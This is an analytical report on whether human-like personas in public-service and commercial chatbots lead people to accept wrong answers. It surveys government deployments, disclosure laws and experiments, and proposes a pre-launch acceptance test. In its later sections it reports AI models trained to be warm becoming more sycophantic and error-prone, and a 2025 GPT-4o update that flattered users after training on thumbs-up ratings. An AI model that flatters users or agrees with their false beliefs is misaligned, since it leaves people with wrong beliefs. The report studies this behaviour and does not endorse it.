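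After these changes, just under 80% of participants understood that the chatbot could be wrong, a lot more than before. But the team had changed the wording of the question as well as the warnings, so it's hard to say how much of the increase came from the warnings. Even a user who knows that one answer in ten is flawed may not know which one. The links to GOV.UK pages under each answer help more with that, if people open them.

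In the phone app, the designers removed the avatar from the chatbot's messages to save space and used colour and contrast to show who had written what, according to the Government Digital Service's *Designing GOV.UK Chat for the GOV.UK app* (2026). People told them that the chatbot felt more capable than they had expected from a government. The designers say they aimed not to overstate what it could do, but a chatbot can seem capable without a face if it answers fluently.

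#### Trust and accuracy

The Government Digital Service says it measured user trust during the pilots, but it hasn't published a figure for trust or compared trust with the accuracy of the answers. It reports instead that 73% of people in the app pilot found the chatbot useful and 64% were satisfied. These percentages appear to come from 45 survey responses, so each has a margin of error of about 13 or 14 points.

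Satisfaction was therefore about the same as in the 2023 survey, when just under 65% of people were satisfied with a less accurate chatbot. This is only weak evidence for the worrying possibility that people are equally happy with good and bad answers, because the surveys were small, the people and products differed, and expectations of AI had probably risen. Speed may also have affected satisfaction. The newer chatbot took an average of 10.7 seconds to answer, and satisfaction rose when the team simulated faster replies. A faster answer isn't more likely to be right, so satisfaction is a poor measure of whether people's trust matches the chatbot's accuracy.

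The web pilot collected much of the data needed for a better comparison. The researchers analysed 576 surveys and the 2,135 questions those respondents had asked, and separately scored 1,084 question-and-answer pairs. If they had scored the answers the survey respondents received, they could have checked whether people were less satisfied after a wrong answer, and how often they opened the source links after right and wrong answers. In Yazan's quiz, people checked right and wrong answers about equally often. If the same were true on GOV.UK, the links would help people who check everything, but their use wouldn't be evidence that users can tell which answers need checking.

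#### After the launch

The chatbot became available in the app without publicity on 26 March 2026, and the government announced it on 14 May. By then, more than 7,800 people had asked it over 15,000 questions, most often about tax, driving and transport, and benefits, according to the Government Digital Service's *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026). *AI chatbot fully integrated into GOV.UK app* (Trendall, 2026) reported that week that the app had 563,000 registered users. Most of these users had therefore not tried the chatbot, and those who had were probably more comfortable with AI than the average citizen.

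The team says performance matched the recent pilot. At 90% accuracy, 15,000 questions could have produced up to 1,500 flawed answers, although the real number is probably lower because the chatbot doesn't answer every question. Most of the flaws may have been harmless omissions, but it matters to users how often an omission changes what they should do.

LITRG told the chatbot, "My pension is £33,000", and asked whether a winter heating payment had to be repaid. The chatbot answered with a confident "No". But repayment depends on a person's total taxable income, so someone with enough other income to pass £35,000 could still have to repay it. The rest of the answer suggested checking this and linked to the right guidance, but a person who stopped reading after "No" would have missed it.

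The wording and official source made this answer sound confident, even without an emoji or smiling face. A voice version might be riskier if listeners catch fewer contradictions than readers do, because they would hear "No" first and might miss the conditions that followed. The designers could address this in text or speech by putting the condition first: "Not if your total taxable income is £35,000 or less."

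LITRG also got good answers. When it asked whether £5,000 in bank interest meant filing a tax return, the chatbot correctly explained that the threshold was £10,000 and that other circumstances could still require one. The group thought that accuracy on tax was below the official 90%, but it had asked far fewer questions, all about tax. It advises users to read the whole answer, follow the links and take a screenshot. Following a link takes perhaps a minute, while a wrong answer about capital gains could cost thousands of pounds, so it makes sense to check even tax answers that look right.

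A randomised trial in Britain may soon show what happens to people after they take a chatbot's advice. The Centre for Homelessness Impact is testing a chatbot that gives housing advice and drafts letters to landlords or the council. The trial will measure whether access to the chatbot reduces the number of people whom councils have a legal duty to help with homelessness. If it does, the advice was useful on balance, even if some of it was wrong. A similar trial could compare two personas, but it would need a very large number of participants to detect a difference because homelessness is rare.

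### Official chatbots without a character

Singapore began a public test of Chat.Gov.SG in August 2026. The official page, SupportGoWhere's *About Chat.Gov.SG (Beta)*, describes it as a way to find government schemes without knowing which agency runs them. The page gives the chatbot no human name, face or life story. According to the page, the chatbot summarises official websites but cannot decide whether someone is eligible, submit an application or guarantee accurate translations. The agencies behind it also say it doesn't replace helplines or officers, according to CNA's *Singapore government beta testing new chatbot to make official information more accessible* (2026).

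The Public Service Division's *Transforming how we work as One Public Service* describes the chatbot, developed with OpenAI, more grandly as a "Trusted Digital Concierge". The word "concierge" gives it a role, even without a name or a face, and suggests someone who knows the building and looks after the guests. "Trusted" describes how the government hopes people will feel about it. Singapore doesn't appear to have published figures for the chatbot's accuracy or for how much people trust it, so we can't tell whether the description fits.

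An earlier Singaporean chatbot took a different approach. In 2021, the Municipal Services Office made its OneService app for reporting potholes, broken lights and litter available as a chatbot on WhatsApp and Telegram. *Singapore's chatbot categorises feedback with AI* (Wray, 2021) reported that the office invited the public to design the bot and give it a "personality". The risk was lower because the bot mainly collected reports and sent them to the right department. Users who liked its personality might have reported more problems, but they had little opportunity to be misled about their rights.

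The United States launched America.gov on 29 September 2026. It opens with a chat box and suggested questions, such as how to change an address with the postal service. Scribner (2026), in *Everything to know about America.gov, Trump's new AI website*, reports that users can type or speak their question, or attach a file. Scribner mentions no name or face for the assistant. Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok power it, but the site doesn't identify them prominently, so the answers appear to come from the government itself.

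The site promises links to official sources, and the assistant declines some requests for tax, legal or financial advice. No one seems to have published a formal evaluation of its accuracy. The Express Tribune's *Trump unveils AI chatbot for US government services* (2026) reports that President Trump signed an order telling all agencies to integrate their websites with America.gov. According to the site, people will be able to complete applications and renewals there by early 2027. Errors will matter more if these plans succeed, because an error in an application could delay a trip or a benefit, which is worse than the nuisance of a wrong answer in a chat about passports.

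At launch, the assistant contradicted some of Trump's claims, including by stating that Joe Biden won the 2020 election. It soon stopped answering certain political questions, though it still contradicted the president on other subjects, according to The Straits Times' *US government's new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026). The change led to speculation that the administration had interfered, a concern that rarely arises with a private company's chatbot. The site promises that third parties never influence the accuracy of its answers, but that promise does not cover the government itself.

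Declining to answer doesn't make anyone believe something false, and a government could reasonably keep its service assistant out of politics. But the episode shows why trust in a public assistant is partly trust in whoever controls it. A reviewer in TechRadar's *I tried America.gov, the new AI-powered front door to the US government* found the site useful but wasn't sure whether to trust its direction. Someone with the same doubts could still sensibly follow its instructions for replacing a Social Security card.

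A chatbot without a persona can also give wrong answers and embarrass the government that runs it. Malaysia shut down the chatbot on its MyGOV service in 2025 after it gave inaccurate and nonsensical answers. *MyGOV AI chatbot is back but it gets some answers wrong* (Wong, 2026) still found errors in the new version, which appeared in August 2026. A government that can't afford to improve both the avatar and the answers should spend the money on the answers.

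### Governments that chose a face

Ukraine's foreign ministry introduced Victoria Shi in May 2024 as a digital spokesperson for consular affairs. She looks and sounds like the singer Rosalie Nombre, who agreed to be the model. The ministry said that its staff write and check her statements, and that AI generates only the figure that presents them. Her videos carry a code that links to the text on the ministry's website, so viewers can recognise fakes.

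She is therefore closer to the avatar in the dental videos than to Maya. Viewers can't ask her an unexpected question and get an invented answer, and the accuracy of her statements depends on the ministry's press office. The link to the text protects people from impostors and lets them reread what they heard. Ukraine doesn't appear to have published how many viewers open the link, or whether people understand or believe her more than a written notice.

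Albania launched Diella in January 2025 as a text assistant on e-Albania, its portal for public services. It later gained a voice and an avatar of a woman in traditional dress, based on the actress Anila Bisha. In September 2025, Prime Minister Edi Rama named Diella as a minister responsible for public procurement, with the stated aim of making government tenders free of corruption.

Diella's title may matter more than her face. People trusted the cartoon Arthur no more than a basic bot, but "minister" implies authority and judgement, much as "AI pharmacist" implies knowledge of medicines. A citizen who asks Diella about a birth certificate might assume that a minister's answer is binding, even though the title doesn't make the system's answers about certificates more accurate. The government has cited the number of documents Diella helped to issue, which measures use. It doesn't appear to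 have published tests of her accuracy or a comparison with the earlier text version, which would have made a good control group.

Australia's Nadia, an earlier assistant, never went into full public service. The National Disability Insurance Agency, which runs the country's disability support scheme, developed it with people with disabilities. The New Zealand company Soul Machines made its animated face, IBM's Watson system was to supply the answers, and the actress Cate Blanchett recorded its voice. The agency shelved the project after reports in 2017 of doubts about whether the technology was ready. Failures of other government computer systems had made officials cautious at the time.

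Nadia's designers had a reason unrelated to trust for giving it a face. Some people who use disability services find long pages of text difficult or impossible to read, and a figure who speaks and reacts might help them get information they would otherwise miss. BIT's participants worked from short web pages, so their results can't show whether a face would help these users. A fair test would give people with disabilities the same answers from a face, a voice and plain text, include some wrong answers, and record what they understood and believed.

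## What rules and guidance say about personas in public services

Since April 2020, the British government has advised public bodies not to give chatbots a human name or face. Iowa tells its agencies that people expect a chatbot to have some personality. The European Union and Texas let public bodies decide whether to use a persona but require them to tell people they are dealing with AI. China restricts how some human-like systems may behave towards users. These rules address different problems, and an agency could follow all of them and still run an assistant whose wrong answers people believe.

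### Advice against a name and a face

In *Using chatbots and webchat tools*, the British government tells public bodies to make clear that the service is automated and to "avoid using a fictional name or an image of a person". It was concerned that users would mistake chatbots for webchat, which looks similar but has a human adviser typing the replies. Users who couldn't tell the two apart sometimes became confused or frustrated, and a name and a photograph would make that mistake easier to make.

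The evidence that this advice prevents overreliance is weaker. In Reani's investment experiment, neither a photograph nor the name "David" significantly changed trust, and people who saw BIT's cartoon Arthur trusted the information no more than people who saw the basic bot. Dropping the name and picture will probably do little to stop users from accepting errors, though an agency that does so won't lose much either.

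The same government advice encourages other human-like cues. It recommends that chatbots take turns, ask questions that help users feel supported, and give "listening cues" to show that they have understood. In its example, "Ok, I'll fetch some data", the tool refers to itself as "I". There is more reason to worry about conversation than about names, because in the experiments by Jones and colleagues, conversations changed far more students' minds than one-line messages did, though the conversations also contained more arguments.

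In *Introducing our new chatbot and webchat guidance and case studies* (2020), the Government Digital Service explains that the principles came from an event where public bodies compared their experiences. It mentions case studies from the driver licensing agency and the justice ministry, but no experiments on names or pictures. Basing advice on shared experience was sensible in 2020, when many chatbots followed scripts or matched keywords. The government lists no update since then, although the designers of GOV.UK Chat have tried many avatars.

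Its less eye-catching recommendations have held up better. It advises public bodies to explain at the start what the tool can't do, let users keep a transcript, and offer a way to reach a person. A transcript lets users check what a spoken answer said and gives them a record if it turns out to be wrong.

### A character that is plainly a machine

The State of Iowa, under the heading "Persona not a person", tells its agencies not to "get caught up in pretending the chatbot is a real person", though it accepts that users look for some character in a chatbot. It also warns against dialogue that sounds like a manual or a faceless institution, and reminds agencies that the bot represents them, "essentially as a person".

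The evidence on tone is a reason to be cautious about that last idea. Yazan's warm chatbot made people more likely to agree with wrong answers, and probably with right ones too. A friendly manner may therefore suit an agency whose answers are nearly always correct and whose users are too suspicious of them, but Iowa's advice doesn't make friendliness depend on accuracy.

Iowa also recommends answers of about 90 to 140 characters. This leaves little room for pleasantries, which may be an advantage, since viewers in Kellij and Kerstholt's study remembered slightly more from the chatbot that used fewer words. It also leaves little room for exceptions, but a careful writer can often include the most important one. For example, "Not if your total taxable income is £35,000 or less" takes about 50 characters.

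Each January, the state's technology department sends agencies their chatbot's questions and answers to review. That works when a chatbot has a fixed list of answers, but a language model writes a new answer each time. An agency that used one would have to review a sample of real conversations, probably more than once a year.

MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, also accepts personas. Its *Chatbot Accessibility Playbook* describes profile pictures as a way to build rapport, but adds that "they should indicate the non-human nature of the bot". Someone using a screen reader, which reads pages aloud, may never learn what the picture shows, so MITRE wants the chatbot to announce that it isn't human and the word "chatbot" to appear prominently.

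One of MITRE's own sample greetings doesn't explicitly say that the speaker is a bot. It gives the bot's name, lists two tasks and offers to connect the user with "a human customer support representative". An attentive user can infer from this offer that the speaker isn't human, but someone worried about an unpaid bill might not.

An agency that adopts MITRE's compromise probably loses little trust. In the dental videos that Benadof and colleagues tested, the realistic avatar's advantage over the animated one seemed to disappear once both carried an AI label. If that pattern holds, an agency that is open about using AI would gain little by making its avatar look like a photograph.

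### Laws that require a notice

In the European Union, Article 50 of the AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. Its first paragraph requires providers to design AI systems that interact directly with people so that those people are told they are dealing with AI. A public body counts as a provider if it builds a chatbot, or has one built, and puts it into service under its own name. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) lists public-service chatbots, voice assistants and avatars among the systems covered. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act.

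The duty applies only to systems that can hold a two-way exchange. It wouldn't apply if an EU ministry copied Victoria Shi, Ukraine's digital spokesperson, because viewers couldn't ask her questions. The ministry would still have to consider a separate duty in the same article to label deepfakes, because she closely resembles a real singer and viewers might mistake the video for a recording of a person.

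The Digital Omnibus, a 2026 law that amended the AI Act, left the duty to tell people they are dealing with AI on its original schedule. It delayed the duty to put machine-readable marks on AI-generated content, but only for systems on the market before August, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* by AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator. That delay ended on 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*. National authorities do most of the enforcement, and fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover.

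The European Commission thinks a single prominent notice before the first exchange will usually be enough to tell people they are dealing with an AI. A voice assistant should say this aloud, because a tone or jingle isn't sufficient. A line buried in the terms and conditions doesn't count, and neither does the word "assistant" by itself. The Commission expects periodic reminders where people are at greater risk of being misled, such as in health advice, legal assistance and complaints handling, which make up nearly all the work of many public assistants.

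A provider can omit the notice if it is obvious to a reasonably observant person that they are dealing with AI, but the Commission reads this exception narrowly. There must be "almost no doubt left", and a human-sounding voice or a human profile picture makes the AI less obvious. A service open to the general public can't rely on the exception if its users include children, older people or others who may not recognise the AI.

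A persona therefore affects how carefully an agency has to disclose the AI, but not whether the agency may use the persona. The Commission lists "human-like representations that may mislead users" among the things that cannot serve as the notice. An EU tax office could give its chatbot a photorealistic face, a soothing voice and the title "senior adviser", and still meet this duty with one clear sentence at the start. Other laws against misleading people might still apply.

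Texas imposes a similar duty directly on government. Since 1 January 2026, the Texas Legislature's *Business and Commerce Code* (2025) has required governmental agencies that offer an AI system to consumers to tell them, before or at the time of the interaction, that they are interacting with AI. This applies "regardless of whether it would be obvious to a reasonable consumer". The notice must be conspicuous, in plain language and free of dark patterns (designs that trick or pressure users).

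Texas lets an agency give the notice through a link to a separate web page, but the European Commission regards a disclosure that appears only at a web address as insufficient. The Texan duty covers more situations than the European one, but fewer people may see the notice in each, because people seldom open links they don't need.

It is also unclear which public bodies in Texas must comply. The chapter defines "governmental entity" to exclude public universities and hospital districts, but the disclosure section uses the phrase "governmental agency", which the chapter doesn't define. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the rule, and an agency has 60 days to correct a violation before a case can begin. Someone who mistook a chatbot for an official can complain but can't sue under this chapter. The disclosure section doesn't limit the assistant's name, face, voice or tone.

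### China's limits on behaviour

China comes closer to regulating personas themselves. Five government bodies issued interim measures on "anthropomorphic" AI services on 10 April 2026, and these took effect on 15 July (Jiang, 2026, *Top cyberspace regulator to regulate AI services that offer emotional interaction*). The measures cover services that imitate a person's character, thinking and way of communicating, and that maintain an emotional relationship with the user.

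Most government assistants fall outside that definition. The measures exclude customer service, question answering and work assistants if they involve no sustained emotional interaction, according to the Hong Kong China News Agency's *中國施行AI擬人互動服務管理辦法* (2026). A Chinese city could give its parking chatbot a human face without falling under these rules. If the city offered lonely pensioners an AI companion, the rules would probably apply even if the companion had no face.

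Providers of covered services must remind users that they are dealing with AI, and must use pop-ups or other prominent reminders when someone shows signs of dependence. They must not "excessively cater to users", make them emotionally dependent, or manipulate their emotions to lead them into unreasonable decisions, according to the Economic Information Daily's *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (2026).

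The experiments support these prohibitions more than they would support a ban on pictures. Jones's chatbots tended to succeed when they flattered people, and people agreed more with Yazan's warm chatbot. "Excessively" is hard to measure, though. A regulator could count compliments, but a chatbot that says "good question" to everyone may be less harmful than one that praises users only when they are about to accept a bad answer.

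China has also drafted rules for avatars, which define digital humans as virtual figures that simulate human appearance and behaviour (Li, 2026, *Draft rules to regulate digital human services*). The consultation closed on 6 May 2026 and the regulator was then processing the comments, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cybersecurity regulation in Administrative Measures for Digital Virtual Human Information Services* (2026). These rules could affect the parking chatbot's face, which the July measures do not cover.

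### Whether a notice changes what people believe

The European Commission says the AI notice should help people avoid overreliance and calibrate their trust. It plausibly can for someone who thinks an official is typing. In a German experiment, 1,059 people read the same information about nanoparticles in sunscreen from either a chatbot or a scientist. They rated the scientist's trustworthiness at 5.64 out of 7 and the chatbot's at 5.11, a gap of about half a standard deviation. Someone who thought a professor had written an answer would probably trust it somewhat less after learning it came from a chatbot.

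Most people who use a chatbot already know that it is one. Participants in Yazan's quiz knew, and so did Marcoccia's film viewers, a large number of whom adopted the AI's wrong answers. A notice that the answers come from an AI gives such people no new information, and they still don't know which answers are wrong.

The sunscreen experiment also shows that a system can influence people who know what it is. Some participants saw all the text at once, while others saw it appear gradually with typing indicators, as in a live chat. People rated the source, whether chatbot or scientist, as more objective when the text appeared gradually. The researchers had expected the opposite. The notices that EU and Texas law require would not warn users about the effect of typing indicators.

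Many developers add a different kind of notice warning that the AI may be wrong. The same researchers tested such a warning in an earlier experiment with 508 people in Germany. Participants imagined that a friend wanted advice about sunscreen with nanoparticles, then read a conversation in which a chatbot called ChatAI answered questions about the sunscreen. Half first read a disclaimer that the chatbot's data came from unknown sources and might be of poor quality.

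The disclaimer had no significant effect on how trustworthy people found ChatAI or how credible they found its answers. It made the chatbot seem slightly less objective, but the difference was smaller than the minimum the researchers had set in advance as meaningful. All three ratings were much more closely linked to people's general attitudes to chatbots than to the disclaimer.

This is good evidence that a generic disclaimer doesn't change people's opinions much, but it doesn't show that disclaimers have no effect. The estimated fall in trustworthiness was about 0.14 standard deviations, and a rough calculation from the published statistics suggests that the true fall could be anywhere from zero to about 0.3. An effect of that size could matter for a service with millions of users.

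Many participants seem to have missed or forgotten the disclaimer, since 55% failed a check on what they had been told about the chatbot's data. Excluding them didn't produce a significant effect, but it removed more than half the sample. Timed messages within the conversation, like those in GOV.UK Chat, may be harder to miss.

ChatAI's answers were all accurate, so a disclaimer that sharply reduced trust would have made people's judgement worse. An effective warning would reduce belief in wrong answers without reducing belief in right ones. A general statement about chatbots is unlikely to do that. A message such as "I couldn't find a page that covers gifts to a sister" would give users something specific to act on, as long as the system showed such messages mostly when its answers were weak.

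### The case for a persona

People who favour personas in public services argue first that they help citizens who struggle with written information. Some people can't read a web page, however accurate it is, and someone with a learning disability or working in an unfamiliar second language may be unable to complete a long form. Nadia's designers in Australia wanted to help such people with a figure that could speak and react. Chinese regulators also encourage human-like services that keep older people company or support people with special needs, but they restrict emotional manipulation.

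Supporters of personas also care about comfort. Many people find government offices intimidating, and someone ashamed of a debt may put off asking about it until the problem has grown. MITRE values a picture because it builds rapport, and Iowa doesn't want its chatbots to sound like a faceless institution. Supporters would say the extra trust does people good if a friendly character persuades them to ask in time.

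The laboratory experiments largely miss this benefit because everyone in them uses the system. For a public service, the relevant comparison may be between a person asking Maya and the same person asking no one. This can change the totals considerably. Suppose 500 people a week each ask a plain text assistant one question, and an avatar attracts another 100 who would otherwise have gone without an answer. Suppose also that the assistant is right 90% of the time. As in the invented example at the start, people accept 80% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones from text, and 88% of right answers and 55% of wrong ones from the avatar.

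Among the original 500 people, the avatar leads 36 more to accept a right answer and 7.5 more to accept a wrong one. Among the 100 newcomers, about 79 accept a right answer and 5.5 a wrong one. Altogether, 115 more people act on correct information and 13 more on false information. The avatar would be worth having unless accepting a wrong answer did about nine times as much harm as missing a right one. Without the newcomers, that threshold was 4.8 times.

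The case for personas depends on whether they attract people who would otherwise go without help. Most people in BIT's trial ignored Arthur, but they had a short, readable web page in front of them and were not the people supporters of personas hope to reach. An agency would have to count how many of its new users had previously gone without help and how many had switched from the helpline.

An agency can also provide much of the same access without a character. Text-to-speech can read out an answer without a name, a face or a life story, and Maya's face does not help users who cannot see it. Simpler wording helps people who read slowly, with or without a persona. Access is therefore a stronger reason to offer voice and plain language than to add the rest of the persona, unless the agency can show that the character itself brings people in or helps them understand.

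In Gaiser and Utz's experiments, listeners were worse than readers at telling true answers from false ones. The obvious remedy, a transcript, may not work for people who need the voice because they can't read easily. For them, the assistant should state any condition before the conclusion, offer to repeat the answer slowly, and make it easy to reach an official by phone.

### A test before launch

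Neither Article 50's duty to inform users nor the Texas law requires an agency to find out whether its persona leads people to accept more wrong answers. MITRE suggests asking users after a trial how clearly the chatbot communicated that it wasn't human, which checks the notice but not whether users accept wrong answers. An agency could check that before launch by running the acceptance test on its own service.

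It would begin with real questions from its helpline and webchat records. Staff would prepare a right and a wrong answer to each, preferably using mistakes the system made in trials, since invented mistakes may be easier to spot. Every participant would see some right answers and some wrong ones. For each question, half the participants would get the right answer and half the wrong one, so that an unusually easy question couldn't distort the comparison.

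A computer would then randomly assign each person to the planned persona or to a plain version that gave the same facts in the same order. If the persona speaks, a third group should hear a plain synthetic voice with no name or face. Otherwise the agency might mistake the effect of hearing the facts, instead of reading them, for an effect of the persona. Every version should carry the AI notice that the public will see, because the agency needs to know how the persona affects people who have been told they are using AI.

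Participants should decide what they would do, such as claim a benefit, file a tax return or phone the office, and be free to open the source links before deciding. Afterwards, the agency must give everyone the correct answers so that the test doesn't leave people with false beliefs about their taxes.

Before collecting data, the agency would publish the largest rise it would tolerate in how often users accept wrong answers, such as five percentage points. The persona would pass only if the whole margin of error around the measured rise lay below that limit. Requiring only "no significant difference" would be too easy a standard, because a very small test nearly always produces that result.

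This requires a fairly large sample. For an 80% chance of passing, the agency needs about 475 people per version, each judging four wrong answers. The calculation assumes that people accept 40% of wrong answers from the plain version, that the persona makes no difference, and that the correlation between one person's responses is 0.2. It uses a one-sided 95% confidence limit. With a limit of ten points, about 120 people per version would be enough.

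Those numbers apply separately to each group about which the agency wants a firm answer. It should choose the groups in advance and recruit extra people from the ones the persona is supposed to help, such as older people, people who read with difficulty and screen reader users. The invented results below show why an overall average isn't enough.

| | Plain version | Persona | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
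| Read easily: right answers accepted | 80% | 82% | +2 points |
| Read easily: wrong answers accepted | 40% | 43% | +3 points |
| Read with difficulty: right answers accepted | 55% | 75% | +20 points |
| Read with difficulty: wrong answers accepted | 35% | 42% | +7 points |

If a fifth of users read with difficulty, acceptance of wrong answers rises by 3.8 points overall. That is below the five-point limit, but the rise among these users is seven points, so the persona exceeds the limit for them. They are also the people it helps most. With a system that is right 90% of the time, they would accept 18 more right answers and only 0.7 more wrong ones out of every hundred answers. Withdrawing the persona would leave them worse off unless accepting a wrong answer did about 26 times as much harm as rejecting a right one.

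If a persona fails the limit, the agency should therefore consider the stakes before it decides what to do. It might keep the persona for questions about bin collections, where a mistake means waiting another week for a collection, and pass questions about capital gains to an official. It could also make the plain version the default and let people turn the persona on, although people who choose the persona may respond differently from those assigned to it by a computer.

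The agency would also need to repeat the calculation whenever it changed the model behind the assistant. At 76% accuracy, the earliest benchmark for GOV.UK Chat, the same seven-point rise would mean 1.7 more accepted errors per hundred answers, even if the persona stayed the same.

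## Should a persona count as part of alignment?

An AI system is usually called aligned if it does what its users and developers intend. A shopper who asks Maya about the refund deadline for a kettle wants to know the real deadline. If she ends up believing the wrong one, the system has failed her, even if every sentence was accurate. Alignment in this sense includes leaving users with accurate beliefs, so a persona could be part of it.

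A developer can give a finished answer a face, a synthetic voice or a name without changing its words. These choices make up the interface layer. A developer can also train the model to be warm, blunt or playful. This trained character changes the wording of the model's answers and possibly their factual claims.

If the name "Maya" appears only at the top of the chat window, it is part of the interface. But a company can also put the persona into a system prompt, the instructions the model receives before the user's first message. If those instructions describe Maya as a cheerful woman who loves helping people, the model may write different answers, much as the extroverted adviser in Takayanagi's experiment gave worse financial advice. The company can check for this by comparing the text of the answers with and without the persona.

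### Training a model to be warm

The best evidence that character can affect accuracy comes from *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, by Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) of the Oxford Internet Institute. They trained five language models to write more warmly and compared each with its original version. The models were GPT-4o, Mistral-Small, Qwen-32b and two sizes of Llama, all released in 2024.

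The researchers started with 1,617 real conversations between people and ChatGPT, which contained 3,667 replies. They told GPT-4o to rewrite each reply to sound like a message from a close, supportive friend, without changing the facts. They then trained the five models a little further on the rewritten replies, a process called fine-tuning, and asked the original and warm models the same factual questions.

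| Type of question | Average rise in error rate after warmth training |
|---|---|
| Medical knowledge | 8.6 points |
| Common misconceptions | 8.4 points |
| Conspiracy theories and disinformation | 5.4 points |
| Trivia | 4.9 points |

The original models had error rates between 4% and 35%, depending on the model and the task. Warmth training raised the chance of a wrong answer by 7.4 percentage points on average. That is below the rise of 10 to 30 points given in the paper's abstract, and even the averages for the hardest versions of the questions reach only about 12 points.

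The warm Mistral-Small gave one of the wrong answers when the researchers asked who had resigned as leader of the Scottish National Party in July 2000. It apologised for an earlier mix-up that had never happened, thanked the user for pointing it out, and named John Swinney. The correct answer was Alex Salmond, whom Swinney succeeded.

#### Agreeing with false beliefs

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with users or tell them what they want to hear, even when those users are wrong. To test for it, the researchers added a false belief to each question, as in "What is the capital of France? I think the answer is London." The false beliefs made the original models less accurate too, but the warm models had an error rate 11 percentage points higher than the originals.

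The researchers also added personal remarks to the questions. The gap between the warm and original models grew from 7.4 points to 11.9 when users said they were sad, and narrowed to 5.2 when they expressed admiration for the model. Anger, happiness and expressions of closeness made no significant difference. A worried person asking about a symptom may get worse answers from a warm model than a cheerful person asking the same question.

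#### Was it the warmth?

Fine-tuning can damage a model whatever the examples contain, so the researchers checked several other explanations for the errors. The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except that the smallest Llama lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. They also refused harmful requests about as often. Warm replies were shorter, but warmth training still raised the error rate by 7 points after the researchers adjusted for length.

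In the most informative check, the researchers fine-tuned three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, concise style. These models' error rates ranged from 3 percentage points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower. Fine-tuning alone therefore can't explain the warm models' loss of accuracy, although the two styles may differ in more than warmth.

The rewriting instructions also asked GPT-4o to validate users' feelings. A model might not learn the difference between validating a feeling and agreeing with a claim from a few thousand examples. Some of the harm may therefore come from training on validation, and a model trained only to be polite and cheerful might lose less accuracy.

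When the researchers asked for warmth in a system prompt instead of training for it, accuracy also fell, but less consistently and usually by less. When the questions included false beliefs, accuracy fell by up to 14 points for Qwen-32b and 12 points for the larger Llama. A company that only writes a friendly system prompt for Maya should therefore still test her answers.

The published version makes more cautious claims than the first version, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025). In the first version, the researchers tested cold training on only two models and reported that cold models made significantly fewer errors than warm ones in around 90% of the conditions. That figure fell to 79% after they added GPT-4o. They now state that other ways of making a model warm may not have the same effect.

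Developers of current models may have better methods. The researchers suggest that training could reward warmth and accuracy together, or use examples of people who disagree kindly, such as skilled therapists. We don't yet know whether either method works. If one does, the loss of accuracy is a flaw in one method of training rather than an unavoidable result of friendliness.

#### When a warm model meets a trusting reader

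Training a model to be warm could harm users by making it wrong more often and by making people more willing to accept its errors. In the reconstruction of Yazan's quiz, people accepted 75% of a neutral chatbot's right answers and 35% of its wrong ones, compared with 85% and 53% for a warm chatbot. For a rough calculation of the combined effect, suppose that a neutral model gets 20 of every 100 questions wrong and that warmth training adds 7.4 errors.

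| Out of 100 answers | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral model | 60 | 7.0 |
| Same answers in a warm tone | 68 | 10.6 |
| Model trained to be warm | 61.7 | 14.5 |

If the facts stay the same, a warm tone leads people to accept 8 more right answers and 3.6 more wrong ones, which could be worthwhile when errors do little harm. A model trained to be warm gives fewer right answers, so most of the gain in accepted right answers disappears, while the number of accepted errors doubles. These totals are only illustrative because the percentages come from different models and questions.

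### The case for including persona

People can mislead each other without saying anything false. A seller who has sold only one kettle can truthfully tell the next buyer that "nobody has complained about this kettle", but this leaves the buyer with a false belief. If honesty depends on what the listener comes to believe, then a system's honesty depends on its manner as well as its statements. Experiments can't settle this claim, because it concerns what honesty requires.

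Developers already accept part of the case for counting a persona as part of alignment. In Claude's constitution, which describes how the model should behave, Anthropic asks Claude to avoid creating false impressions through technically true statements or selective framing. OpenAI's equivalent document, the Model Spec, defines honesty as being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). That definition concerns what the model states, but OpenAI also wants its models to strengthen people's ability to understand and choose for themselves. A persona that made errors harder to spot would work against that goal.

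A confident voice might also lead people to overlook carefully worded uncertainty. If Maya says "I think it's thirty days, but check the shop's terms" in a bright, assured voice, the shopper may remember the thirty days and forget the rest. The evidence for this is indirect. Students in Carter's study used a rising tone to spot bad advice, so people can use tone of voice to judge when to doubt a system, at least after practice. Listeners in Gaiser and Utz's study found false answers more credible than readers did. A direct test would be to play the same cautious sentence in a confident voice and a hesitant one, and compare how many people then checked the terms.

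The evidence is better that human ratings can reward manner over truth. Developers often have people rate or compare a model's answers, then train the model to produce more of the kind they liked. In their paper on overreliance, Ibrahim and colleagues cite research showing that raters often prefer answers that sound confident, whether or not they are correct, and that this kind of training can increase sycophancy.

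*SpecEval* (2025), a paper on whether models follow their developers' published rules, recounts that an April 2025 update to GPT-4o made the model excessively sycophantic, which OpenAI's Model Spec discouraged. OpenAI attributed the sycophancy partly to a new training signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, and later reversed the update.

Such ratings miss some errors, because a shopper who believes a wrong deadline has no reason to press thumbs-down. If a pleasant voice makes people believe more errors, voice users would flag fewer of them, and training on their ratings could make the model worse. This last step is plausible but needs testing. The GPT-4o update shows that ratings can encourage flattery, but it doesn't show that a voice distorts ratings.

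### Objections and replies

Most of the faces and names that researchers have tested changed trust very little, as in Schimmelpfennig's trust game and BIT's trial of the cartoon Arthur. If a face hardly changes what people do, alignment researchers have more urgent problems to work on.

A small effect on trust can add up across many users, which makes it worth measuring but doesn't make it harmful. If a popular assistant gives a million wrong answers and nine million right ones a day, and a new voice makes people one percentage point more likely to accept either kind, people will accept 10,000 more wrong answers a day, but also 90,000 more right ones. To detect an effect that small on wrong answers, an experiment would need roughly 38,000 people in each group, assuming that each person judged one wrong answer and about 40% accepted it.

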